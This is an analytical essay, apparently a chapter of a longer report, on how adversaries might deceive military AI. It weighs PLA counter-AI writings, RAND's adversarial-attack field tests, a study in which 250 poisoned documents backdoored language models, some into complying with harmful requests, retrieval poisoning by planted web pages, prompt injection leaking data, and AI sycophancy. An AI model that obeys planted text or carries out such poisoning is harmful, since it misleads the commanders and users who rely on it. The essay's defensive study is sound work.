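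PLA writers see deceiving an enemy's AI as a continuation of an old practice. In April 2021, another article in PLA Daily (2021) described how the Allies hid their plan to land in Normandy. For every reconnaissance aircraft they sent to Normandy, they sent two to Calais, and they kept the same ratio for targets bombed and tons of bombs dropped. The writer called this data deception and predicted that its targets would expand from people to machines.

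Action against algorithms exploits how a system reaches its answer. The methods include inputs designed to cause errors, interference with the "reward" signals that some systems use to rate their actions, and tricks that make a system search fruitlessly. PLA analysts also advise planners to study how an enemy's algorithm makes decisions and then manoeuvre in ways it wouldn't predict. The nearest traditional equivalent is the feint, which also depends on knowing what the opponent expects.

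Attacks on computing power stop the enemy's AI or slow it down. A "hard kill" is a physical or cyber attack on data centres and the links between them. A "soft kill" fills the battlefield with electromagnetic noise. Like traditional jamming, the noise is meant to block receivers, but it is also meant to use up scarce processing time. The labels aren't used consistently, since a 2024 study by PLA researchers also counts data pollution and hidden backdoors as soft kill.

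### The exercise at Zhurihe

Singer and Graham open with a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. In Chinese exercises, Red usually plays the PLA and Blue its opponent. Blue fired on what it took to be Red's artillery and appeared to destroy one battery after another. When Blue started moving its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers halted the exercise and revealed that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units.

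The Red commander said afterwards that he had filled the range with decoy guns and what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting selected the fakes, so Blue wasted its fire and revealed its gun positions by shooting.

The story is weak evidence that the AI was the problem. Singer and Graham don't date the exercise or describe Blue's targeting software. They don't say how many decoys Red used, or whether anyone on Blue's side checked the targets before firing. The explanation comes from the winning commander, and controllers decided which guns counted as destroyed. Armies also have reason to publicise exercises with a clear lesson.

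The bigger gap is that nobody reports running the same attack with and without AI, which the PLA would need to do to show that AI made things worse. Decoy guns fooled human observers long before AI existed, and Blue's gunners might have fired at these without any help from software. The exercise does suggest that PLA commanders practise deceiving AI-assisted targeting and value the result, but it provides little evidence of how an American system would have performed.

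### Doctrine, training and proven capability

Calling some of this material "doctrine" would overstate its authority. PLA Daily printed its 2020 and 2021 articles on its Military Forum page, where contributors discuss theory. A newspaper run by the military is unlikely to print ideas that its leaders reject outright, but a theory article is not an order. Chinese journals discuss the subject too. Tong Shouwei and Huang Shuhai (2024), in *Offensive and defensive operations and future trends of intelligent warfare*, call for faster work on a combined system of attack and defence. They work at an engineering institute in Chongqing, and their recommendations don't show what the PLA has adopted.

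The training examples are more concrete, but they mostly show the Chinese side learning to see through deception rather than to deceive an enemy. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, so that pilots had to tell them apart. A 2024 study proposed a way for underwater drones to ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship. Singer and Graham cite the 2023 drill as a sign that the PLA is putting its counter-AI ideas into action, but it took place almost two years before the 2025 articles on which they mainly rely. The drill may reflect earlier versions of the same thinking, or just the ordinary need to recognise decoys.

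Chinese companies sell equipment that could help deceive an enemy's AI. Huaqin Technology markets camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors, and JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. Chengdu M&S Electronics lists equipment that generates false targets. These are sales claims and don't show how the products perform against a particular recognition system.

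The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* (2026) summarises work by three Georgetown University researchers who read thousands of PLA procurement requests from the past three years. They found projects on target acquisition, decision support and deepfakes for manipulating how adversaries see a situation. Many had short deadlines, which suggests quick and fairly cheap experiments. Some of those will have failed, but the requests don't show which.

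Official boasts are even weaker evidence. In 2024 China's state broadcaster said that trucks could launch swarms of up to 200 drones able to carry out reconnaissance, strikes and deception, according to Hindustan Times' *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes* (2026). The PLA last fought a war in the late 1970s, so it has no recent combat record to check such claims against. None of these sources documents a case of the PLA fooling an American military AI system. The public evidence gives a good picture of what Chinese planners want to do but little indication of whether it works.

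### The PLA's worries about its own machines

The same newspaper has warned for years that Chinese AI has the same weaknesses. In May 2020 a contributor to PLA Daily (2020) wrote that algorithms built on large amounts of data were still vulnerable to poisoned data. He pointed out that breaking into and sabotaging a potential enemy's systems is normal in war. He also expected states to field unreliable AI anyway because no great power would risk falling behind, an argument similar to Kane and Chaudhry's.

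Commanders are also under strong pressure to act quickly. On 18 May 2021, a writer in PLA Daily (2021) called decisions based only on a commander's experience dull and slow. He said the cycle from observing a target to acting on it had taken about three days in the 1991 Gulf War and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and that drones had made it almost instant in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. If he was right about the pace, a commander who stops to question the machine may lose the chance to act.

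PLA Daily has called for training commanders to question AI advice well. Singer and Graham report that in April 2025 the newspaper warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify the bias in a system's training data. It recommended adding deception to simulations and running war games in which officers practise spotting bad advice and overruling it. Later commentary added that instructors should see when an officer overrides a wrong algorithm and make the officer explain why. The explanation matters because an officer who rejects everything the system suggests would also catch all its mistakes. Whether such training works is a question for research on automation bias.

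In June 2026 the paper turned to generative AI. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the paper described models altering facts to suit their users' biases as a "severe threat". Sputnik Arabic, a Russian state outlet, lists the paper's proposed remedies. For sensitive tasks, a system should display its assumptions, the evidence against its answer, alternative scenarios and the level of risk. Staff should compare the answers of different models, and a human should make the final decision.

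The warning concerned a fault that arises without any enemy action, but an enemy could exploit it. The 2021 article on Normandy says that deceivers manufacture false data partly to fit what an opponent already believes. If a model's output also tends to favour its commander's views, a small amount of planted evidence may have more effect. None of the sources described here tested this, and it would apply equally to an American commander.

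Emil Michael's suggestion that China might replace human judgement with AI because its leaders distrust their officers now has partial support. The Georgetown researchers also think the leadership distrusts its chain of command, and they say decision-support systems are meant to make up for the PLA's lack of combat experience. Supporting commanders' decisions falls short of replacing commanders, which PLA Daily has long said AI can't do. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the newspaper's assurance will hold.

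The PLA is acquiring language models of its own. Two House committees found procurement records in which it sought servers to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system, according to a syndicated news story, *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The PLA has also explored using several Chinese models on isolated networks for software development and AI agents. Isolation makes it harder for an outsider to reach a model directly, but staff could still copy a false report onto the network.

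### The Australian case for breaking AI rather than matching it

If AI can be fooled cheaply, a country that can't afford the best AI might do better to attack other countries' AI. Two writers have made this case on The Forge, a professional education site run by Australia's Department of Defence. Their essays are not official policy, and each carries a notice that the views are the author's own. Neither gives the author's rank or post.

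*Operations in deception* (Simpson, 2020) gives more detail on method. Its target is the enemy's "sensing grid", an AI system that combines reports from every sensor into one picture and predicts what an opponent will do. Simpson considers the grid weakest at the stage where it sorts activity into normal and abnormal, because an error there affects every later step. Nobody has real data from a future war, so the grid's builders must train it partly on simulations that reflect their beliefs about the opponent. The opponent could shape those beliefs through ordinary strategic deception, and the enemy would then poison its own training data.

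Simpson also suggests keeping preparations below the level that triggers an alarm, or changing routines so gradually that the system comes to treat unusual activity as normal. Both require good intelligence about how the enemy's system works, and finding out which decoy to build may be expensive even if the decoy itself is cheap.

In *A Case for Hybrid Counter-AI*, Boris Lopez (2026) argues that Australia can't win an AI race against China or the United States and should aim to make opponents doubt their own systems. He would combine strong defences with selected attacks, an approach he associates with Israel and Singapore.

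His comparison of budgets contains a serious error. He writes that the United States spent and allocated about $875 billion on AI in 2022, but his own table lists only $767 billion for all US defence spending that year. The same table lists pledged American defence research on AI at between $0.8 billion and $2.5 billion a year. Australia is still far behind, with half a billion dollars over a decade for its main technology fund by his figure, but the gap is much smaller than his text suggests.

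Lopez says his full strategy would need the same resources as developing AI, and probably as much time. This is a more serious difficulty, because it undercuts the claim that breaking AI takes fewer resources than building it. He therefore proposes two stopgaps. "Data Deserts" would deny the enemy information through jamming, false signals, silence and the removal of government material from the internet. "Inverse Logic" would present the enemy's system with decoys and movements so odd that it can't interpret them. Both rely largely on what armed forces already know how to do, which makes this part of his case more convincing than the rest.

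He openly acknowledges the risks. An enemy system might respond to apparently irrational behaviour by recommending aggressive action, and allies might lose trust in a partner that distorts information on this scale. False signals meant for Chinese sensors could also mislead American sensors watching the same sea.

Taiwan has a more immediate reason to want to deceive an enemy's AI. In a Taiwanese navy journal, Zhang Zhiwei's *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* describes Chinese decision systems that can fill gaps in an incomplete picture of the battlefield. Taiwan's navy plans to preserve its ships partly by hiding them, so a system that can infer where they are threatens this plan. Zhang recommends polluting the data and using tactical deception. Alongside these measures, he wants the navy to build its own AI platform.

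### What carries over to language models

Most of these examples involve recognition systems or software that tracks patterns in sensor data. Heat-reflecting paint can mislead a language model only through such a system, as at the ferry crossing. A few writers discuss language models. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an American opinion piece, puts polluting them first among four proposed countermeasures. The academic framework in Wang, Makanju and Shao's *AI Warfare* includes training data, rented AI services and AI-generated content. These proposals and definitions don't show that anyone has carried out such an attack.

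The Normandy example applies to language models better than the paint example does. The Allies changed the balance of evidence that reached German headquarters, and an analyst who counted flights or bombs would have concluded that Calais mattered more. A language model that summarises a collection of reports could be misled in a similar way if an enemy has supplied most of them. The deception also worked on experienced human officers, so a fair test would compare the model's performance with that of the staff who used to do the job.

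Tangredi (2021), in *Sun Tzu Versus AI*, argued that AI may speed up the contest between information and deception without changing its nature. He thought commercial AI often couldn't cope with deceptive data, and he wanted the US military to spend more on sensors that could. Better sensors would help detect a decoy gun, but they would be less useful against a false news story about a ferry, because somebody has to check the source or find a report from the place itself.

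The category of action against algorithms is harder to apply to generative AI. The "logic tricks" that Singer and Graham mention might include prompt injection, but their examples concern drone swarms and targeting. Tencent Cloud sells tools to block prompt injection, so Chinese engineers certainly know about it. Singer and Graham suspect that work on such defences also teaches people how to attack. The same would be true of American red-teaming, so the defensive work is weak evidence of a Chinese plan to attack.

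Lopez's hope of causing "analysis paralysis" looks doubtful for a language model, which may respond to contradictory reports by writing a tidy summary instead of getting stuck. That summary could still harm the enemy, but the deceiver couldn't predict its contents. Simpson's essay is also dated. He wrote it two years before ChatGPT and assumed that a machine wouldn't understand the context of what it observed. A current model can at least compare a report with its background and point out that something seems odd.

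Attacks on computing power carry over most easily, because a large model needs data centres and working communications links whatever kind of data it processes. A smaller model can run without them on a computer in the field, but that computer could be captured.

The deceiver also gets less feedback from a language model. At Zhurihe, Red could see Blue shooting at the wrong guns. An enemy who plants a false document can't see the summary on an American officer's screen. Even if the officer's unit then moves, it may have done so for some other reason. The enemy would have to practise on a copy of the model or a related public one and hope that the real one behaves the same way. This lack of feedback is probably the strongest reason to doubt that success with decoys predicts success with false documents.

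### What a deception gives away

The victim of any deception may also learn how it works. Once Blue's gunners have inspected an inflatable howitzer, they know what to look for, and engineers can add images of it to the training data. A planted document may reveal even more. If the headquarters keeps records of what its model retrieved, investigators can find the document, look for others from the same source and perhaps work out who wrote it.

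Simpson accepts much of this. He says that the advantage from poisoned data won't last, because the enemy's system will learn from its mistakes. But he also says that a single successful deception could permanently damage the enemy's trust in its AI. These claims are hard to reconcile, because an enemy that finds and repairs the fault has a reason to trust the system again. Whether the enemy repairs the system or abandons it would depend on whether its staff can work out what went wrong, and for text that may take a while.

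Publishing these ideas also reveals them to the other side. American trainers can read PLA Daily and look up Chinese decoys in the makers' advertisements. Lopez's essay recommending that doctrine be removed from public websites is itself on a public website of the defence department. He presumably thinks publishing the argument is worth more than keeping it secret, and for general ideas he's probably right. But the value of a working method against a particular system depends on the enemy not knowing about it.

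States therefore have good reason to save their best methods for a war. This makes the lack of public cases hard to interpret, because the public record would look much the same whether or not China had an effective way to mislead American language models. Waiting is also risky for the deceiver, because the Pentagon may have replaced the model by the time the war starts.

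## Whether attacks shown in research work against fielded systems

Between 2013 and 2020, researchers published thousands of papers on fooling AI with specially designed inputs. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, then examined which of these attacks an enemy could carry out in a war. In their 2022 report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, they concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than the academic literature implies. Their work predates ChatGPT and deals with recognition systems and speech software, but it is still worth reading closely because they tried the attacks out, including in a desert test with a Jeep.

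### What the RAND team tried

In the scenario, Blue, the US military, is searching for a valuable enemy asset with drone cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. AI sorts the feeds, and people check only what it flags. Red, the enemy, wants the AI to miss the asset. The team left out decoys meant to cause false alarms, which are central to Chinese thinking on the subject. They also left out attacks that alter the data inside Blue's computers, since an enemy who had broken in that far could do something more destructive.

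Zhang and colleagues first tested how much Red would need to know about the model it was attacking. The model, a small image classifier trained on a public collection of everyday pictures, was right 73 per cent of the time. When Red had a perfect copy of it, the attack cut accuracy to 8 per cent. When Red knew neither the design nor the training data and had to practise on a substitute it had built, accuracy still fell to 18 per cent. Lacking that knowledge weakened the attack by ten percentage points, which fits poorly with the study's summary, where "high knowledge requirements" are given as a main reason why such attacks are difficult. Zhang and colleagues say that this was a toy model and that a good substitute for a real military system would be hard to build. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

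Their evidence on delivery is much stronger. They fixed printed patterns to the Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet, assuming that Red knew everything about the detection software. In computer tests, the patterns had reduced detection to nearly zero. In the desert, the patterns confused the software at about 100 feet but stopped working higher up, where the camera could no longer resolve them. Military aircraft watch from much further away, and the team estimated that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at that distance.

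They added that even if a moving vehicle's pattern worked in 99 frames out of 100, a video camera would still detect the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. That calculation treats each frame as independent. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, and the real gap between detections could be longer. The finding about altitude doesn't depend on this assumption.

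In radar simulations, placing small metal reflectors on vehicles lowered a standard detection score from 57 to 32, but retraining the software on such examples raised it back to 56. The reflectors also show up as bright spots, which invite a closer look. Radio emitters might work better, but they can also deceive human analysts, so an adversary would have no reason to settle for a signal that fools only the AI.

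The speech tests compared a sophisticated attack with cruder ones. Software that identified speakers of Mandarin was right 82 per cent of the time. The sophisticated attack, which adds noise too faint to hear, lowered this to 70 per cent. Ordinary static lowered it to 56 per cent, and reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32 per cent. The comparison wasn't quite fair to the sophisticated attack, which was designed to fool transcription software and did so every time. But it worked only as a digital file. When the team played it into a microphone and sent it by radio, the extra noise this introduced made it fail. The team noted that a newer method had worked through the air in quiet laboratories, and thought attacks on speech software might be getting close to practical use.

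They also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the original researchers had picked their best examples. So the text supports RAND's main conclusion, at least for hiding objects from distant cameras and radar. It gives much less support to the idea that keeping a model secret will protect it.

### What changes when the target reads text

RAND's reassurance comes mostly from the difficulty of delivering a malicious input to a sensor outside the laboratory. Distance blurs a printed pattern, and a radio link adds noise. But a sentence on a web page reaches a language model as written, unless a filter removes it or the search software never selects it.

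The team could ignore digital delivery because Red would first have to break into Blue's network. Red does not need to break in when Blue uses a language model with a search tool, because the system itself fetches pages that Red has posted on the open web.

RAND's point that Red would skip a sophisticated attack if static were enough also has a different implication for language models. For them, the equivalent of static is an ordinary false news story, which requires no knowledge of the model. An officer who accepts RAND's whole argument about drones therefore has good reason to worry about a chatbot that reads foreign media.

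RAND's preferred defence is also harder to apply to text. It recommended combining several kinds of sensor, because a pattern that fools a camera won't fool a radar. It warned against simply taking a majority vote among them, citing the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software had changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds. With text, it is hard even to tell how many sources agree, because copied stories can pass for independent ones.

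### The 250-document experiment

Researchers had generally assumed that to poison a model in training, an enemy would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which for a large model would be an impractical amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute.

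The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. A hundred documents weren't enough, but with 250, models of all four sizes learned the behaviour and wrote normally when the phrase was absent. The largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their training text.

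The team measured the damage by perplexity, roughly how surprising each successive fragment of text is. A rise of 50 meant the writing was visibly worse, and by the end of training the trigger caused rises of more than 200.

Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. One existing model learned to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. Two others, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, learned to comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise have refused. An enemy might have more use for this second behaviour, but the researchers produced it by corrupting fine-tuning data, the smaller set of examples that developers use late in training. An outsider can't add to that set by publishing a web page and would probably need to infiltrate a contractor.

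The press has exaggerated the result. ExecutiveGov, a trade site for US government contractors, reported that 250 documents can put a hidden weakness into a model "of any size". Centrum.cz's Czech article *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* makes the same mistake. The researchers are partly to blame, because two of them, Davies and Gal (2025), wrote "regardless of model size" in an announcement that shares the paper's title. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably many times bigger. In its own account of the work, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour. The number of documents needed stayed level over a twentyfold range of model sizes, so it may well stay level for somewhat larger models, but the experiment doesn't show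 that.

Souly and colleagues also say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. They didn't check whether the implanted behaviour would survive the further training that commercial models go through. Earlier studies have had mixed results on this question. In the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Anthropic thinks attackers find it harder to get a particular document into the training set than to supply enough documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer instead of adding more pages.

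Making a headquarters' model produce gibberish would do an enemy little good, because staff would notice at once. An enemy would gain far more if the model understated troop numbers whenever a certain town was mentioned, but nobody has established how many poisoned documents that would take.

Developers can also screen out known propaganda sources before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) removed Russian propaganda sites, including those of the Pravda network, from its data.

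### The Pravda network in chatbot answers

The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat and unrelated to the newspaper, is the best-known case of someone apparently trying to influence language models from outside. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes about 150 websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, copied from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Hardly anyone seems to read them, and The Decoder reported that one homepage had fewer than a thousand visitors a day.

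The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suspected that the network's real audience was software and named the tactic "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent", which they inferred from how the network operates.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers. Most later articles, including many about national security, rely on this figure.

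*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed research note in Harvard's Misinformation Review, reports a much smaller effect. In April 2025 its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating them from Manchester and Bern to collect 416 answers. Only 5 per cent of the answers supported a false claim. Eight per cent, or 34 answers, cited a Pravda site, and four of those cited it in support of a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Centrum.cz reports that when journalists at the German broadcaster NDR ran 30 queries, chatbots cited the Pravda network in only two, although the network's German edition has published more than 800,000 articles.

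The Harvard note attributes the citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a chatbot that searches for them finds propaganda. All 34 citations came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched stories on Pravda sites, and none came in reply to questions about famous falsehoods that the press had already debunked.

Two studies from 2026 tested other Russian sources. In one, the British think tank Demos asked five models about 50 stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned organisation that the Wagner mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin set up in 2021. The models gave 3,000 answers, according to Miller's *AI Manipulation*. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian news report, says that in 16.6 per cent of answers the models used the material in a way that could spread it, while in 52 per cent they rejected or rebutted the claims.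 OpenAI replied that the model tested was no longer in use and had never been part of the public ChatGPT. In flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a security blogger accepts that a chatbot asked leading questions about invented stories will go along with them about one time in six, but says this doesn't show that Russia designed the websites for that purpose.

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the highest figures. It deliberately tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, topics that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream media don't. Both models repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of their answers, counting answers that attributed the claim to Moscow or cast doubt on it. Mistral presented the claim as true in roughly a third of all its answers, and Claude in a fifth.

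These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things. Both the low and high figures suggest that a chatbot is easiest to mislead on subjects that few reliable sources cover. This is fairly good news for the general public, because most people don't ask about such subjects, but intelligence staff do so routinely. They may need to know whether a particular ferry is running this morning, a question almost certain to have few reliable sources.

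GDI asked a question that a military headquarters might ask, which was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media said it had, but according to GDI it had not. Mistral replied that Russia had taken the village "as of August 2026". Asked eight times, it worded its answer differently each time, with replies ranging from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. An analyst could use Claude's answer, provided that whoever shortened it for the commander kept the caveat.

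The Harvard researchers treat data voids as an alternative to manipulation. The distinction matters less to a military user, because an enemy can benefit from a gap in coverage that it did not create. In wartime, it can also create a gap by keeping reporters away from the front.

All of these figures come from questions that researchers wrote. There is less evidence from ordinary use, but the Ukrainian news site 24tv reported that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to Russian state or pro-Kremlin media in the last three months of 2025. It also reported that Claude supplied nearly a tenth of the referrals to one site, News Pravda. Few people read News Pravda, so these referrals may have come from a small number of people, but they were real users following links that a chatbot gave them.

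### Why planting a document is easier than corrupting a model

To poison a model in training, an enemy has to publish text that the developer will collect and won't filter out, wait months for a new model, and hope that the effect survives the later stages of training. The enemy can't choose which version the Pentagon will install or time the attack to suit an offensive. To poison retrieval, it only has to publish a page that a search will find when someone asks the relevant question. It can test the page on a public chatbot and, if the page has no effect, reword it and try again the same afternoon.

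Such an attack may also need very little text. *I can make your LLM believe what I want*, a blog post by dadaam, describes a study in which five planted texts in a collection of about 2.7 million produced the attacker's chosen answer 97 per cent of the time. The comparison with 250 training documents is imperfect, because the five texts targeted specific questions while the 250 caused a lasting change in the model's behaviour. The study also assumed that the attacker could already add documents to the collection, which is easy on the open web but hard in a library of defence policy.

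Advertisers have already built an industry on the same principle. Companies pay for "generative engine optimisation", which means writing and placing material so that chatbots find and cite it. Miller counts more than 50 firms doing this and puts the market at about $1 billion in 2025. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do research online, cites a news report that companies use the discussion site Reddit to manipulate ChatGPT and Google's AI search. A foreign intelligence service could presumably hire people with the same skills.

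Blocking known propaganda sites is of limited help. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to ignore, those sites turned up in its searches for one of 34 answers, down from 30. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), and the sample was too small to show a difference. One likely explanation is that other sites had repeated the stories. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes how Western outlets pick up a Russian story and drop its origin.

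A military system's exposure therefore depends mostly on whether it reads material from the open web, as GenAI.mil reportedly did by default when it launched.

### Laboratory, civilian and military evidence

RAND's tests, the 250-document experiment and the study with five planted texts are all laboratory demonstrations, in which the researchers controlled the model or its data and nobody was trying to stop them. Demonstrations against commercial products are closer to real conditions. ExecutiveGov mentions one in which hidden instructions made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account, and another in which researchers took over a smart-home system. These show that a product can fail with its ordinary defences switched on, but the attackers were researchers who could take their time and risked nothing if they were caught.

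Real attackers have targeted civilian AI, mostly with crude methods. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, describe several cases in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. In late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious software package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular tool for building AI, and it stole data from the computers that installed it. In early 2024 investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. Opening one could run the attacker's code. Neither case involved misleading a model. Smith and Ingram argue that ordinary hacking of the software around an AI system is often more practical than the mathematical attacks in academic papers, provided the attacker can get into the network.

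The Pravda network is also a civilian case, and the material it publishes does reach chatbot answers. It is less certain that its operators intended this, or that the answers changed what any reader believed or did.

Public sources appear to contain no confirmed case of an enemy misleading a military's generative AI, whether by poisoning, prompt injection or any other method. The decoy exercise at Zhurihe doesn't count as one. ExecutiveGov writes that adversaries are "actively seeking" ways to compromise defence AI and links the danger to GenAI.mil, but its article gives no example and advertises a conference panel on the subject.

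As with China's methods, this absence proves little, since neither the attacker nor the victim has much reason to publicise a successful attack. Language models have also been in wide military use for less than a year. A false report that reached a commander through a chatbot might be recorded as an ordinary intelligence failure, with no mention of the AI.

The lack of cases weakens claims that such attacks are already routine, and the civilian record gives some idea of what to expect. An enemy that wants to mislead a headquarters will probably try false reports on obscure subjects before it tries an attack from a machine-learning paper. Zhang and colleagues recommended that the Pentagon reproduce published attacks against its own working models. GDI's test would be an inexpensive place to start. Staff could ask GenAI.mil a hundred or so questions about minor places near the front and check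 how often it repeats an enemy claim as fact.

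## The counter-adaptation problem: which side adjusts faster

Asking GenAI.mil a hundred questions about villages near the front would show how often it repeats an enemy's claims this week. The test would have to be repeated next month, because by then the enemy may have planted different claims and the Pentagon may have installed a different model. A commander also needs to know how long a tool stays reliable once an enemy is working against it, and how long it then stays unreliable. There seem to be no public figures of this kind for a military language model, but armed forces have faced the same problem with radar, radios and drones, and some of them recorded such figures.

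### One turn of the cycle

The cycle begins when a military fields a tool. The adversary can seldom see the tool, so it watches the effects. At the ferry crossing, it might notice that shells arrive when its lorries cross in clear weather but never when cloud hides the river. It infers that, without pictures, the American headquarters is probably relying on news reports and social media. So it moves the lorries on cloudy nights and plants stories that the ferry has broken down.

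The defender now has to realise both that recent summaries were wrong and that an enemy caused the errors. Engineers then repair the system, perhaps by retraining a model, adding a filter or dropping a source. Testers check that the repair works and hasn't damaged anything else. An official authorises the new version, units start using it, and the adversary goes back to watching the effects.

Either side can misjudge the cause of an event. The enemy may attribute a bombardment to the AI when a human spotter ordered it, then spend weeks trying to evade a tool that wasn't involved. The defender may mistake a planted story for careless journalism and make no repairs.

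### A simple model of the race

Suppose the adversary needs W days to find a workaround, and the tool works perfectly until then and fails completely afterwards. The defender takes D days to notice the workaround and F more days to repair, test, authorise and field a fix, and then the adversary has to start again from nothing. Each cycle lasts W + D + F days and the tool works for W of them, so it works W/(W + D + F) of the time.

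| Days to find a workaround (W) | Days to notice (D) | Days to field a fix (F) | Tool works | Tool fails, nobody knows | Tool fails, staff know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 100 | 20% | 13% | 67% |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 30 | 100 | 10 | 21% | 71% | 7% |

Cutting the time to field a fix from 100 days to 10 raises the working share from 20 to 50 per cent, which is a good argument for the Pentagon's impatience with slow approval. If every fix had to wait a year for approval, the share would be 7 per cent. But if the defender takes 100 days to notice the problem, the share is only about 21 per cent with a 10-day fix and 23 per cent with an instant one. The January strategy requires monthly reports on deployment speed, which would cover part of the time to field a fix (F) but none of the time to notice the problem (D).

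Slow fielding and slow noticing produce almost the same working share, but slow noticing is much more dangerous because staff unknowingly rely on a failed tool 71 per cent of the time, rather than 13 per cent. The formula gives equal weight to a day of being misled and a day of waiting for a repair, so it understates the importance of D for a tool that writes summaries.

Scheduled updates can defeat a workaround even if nobody has noticed the fault. Suppose a new model arrives every 30 days and always defeats the old workaround. An enemy who needs 30 days to find a new workaround never gets to use it. If the enemy needs 10 days, the tool works a third of the time, and if the enemy needs half a day, it works less than 2 per cent of the time. If only half of the updates defeat the old workaround, the tool works about a sixth of the time against the enemy who needs 10 days. The Pentagon could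 measure how often updates defeat old workarounds fairly cheaply, by keeping every attack that has worked and trying them all on each new model.

The model ignores that most workarounds succeed only some of the time, and that an enemy may find several and save the best for an offensive. It also leaves out changes in W, which can grow as engineers remove the easy weaknesses or shrink as the enemy learns how its opponent thinks. It assumes that a fix reaches every unit at once and that the three numbers are independent. But F includes testing, so a defender who skips the tests may field a fix that doesn't last as long. If F falls from 100 days to 10 but the hasty fix survives only 5 days, the tool works 14 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the slow defender.

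### Being hard to predict

The defender can also make W longer by being unpredictable. Suppose a headquarters has two detectors for planted documents. Each catches 30 per cent of those an enemy has tailored to it and 90 per cent of all others. If the headquarters always uses the same detector, the enemy prepares for that one and the headquarters catches 30 per cent. If it chooses between the two at random for each document, the enemy prepares for the wrong one half the time, and the headquarters catches 60 per cent on average without improving either detector.

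Running both detectors on every document would be better still. If their errors are unrelated, together they catch 93 per cent of attempts designed to get past only one of them. Choosing one at random makes sense when running both would take too long, cost too much or block too many legitimate documents.

The gain disappears if both detectors share a weakness, as models from different suppliers may. The enemy can also improve its odds by planting more documents. If the catch rate is 60 per cent, planting three gives it a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one through. But the headquarters then has a 94 per cent chance of catching at least one, compared with 66 per cent with the single predictable detector. Each catch is a warning, so randomness can shorten D as well as lengthen W.

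Radio engineers have long used a version of this idea. In frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver jump between channels in a shared sequence, and an enemy who can't predict the next channel has to spread its jamming over all of them. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian drone links that hop and switch channels automatically and have held up well against Russian jamming. Their hopping pattern is predictable, so the Russians could in theory imitate the signal, but they have had more success with plain noise. A defense that is only partly unpredictable can be enough if the opponent doesn't exploit its pattern.

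A headquarters has to be careful about what it randomizes. If the software picked a different model for each summary, two analysts could get different accounts of the same crossing and would find it harder to tell when something was wrong. Varying the checks on incoming documents avoids that problem.

### Radar and jamming, 1942 to 1944

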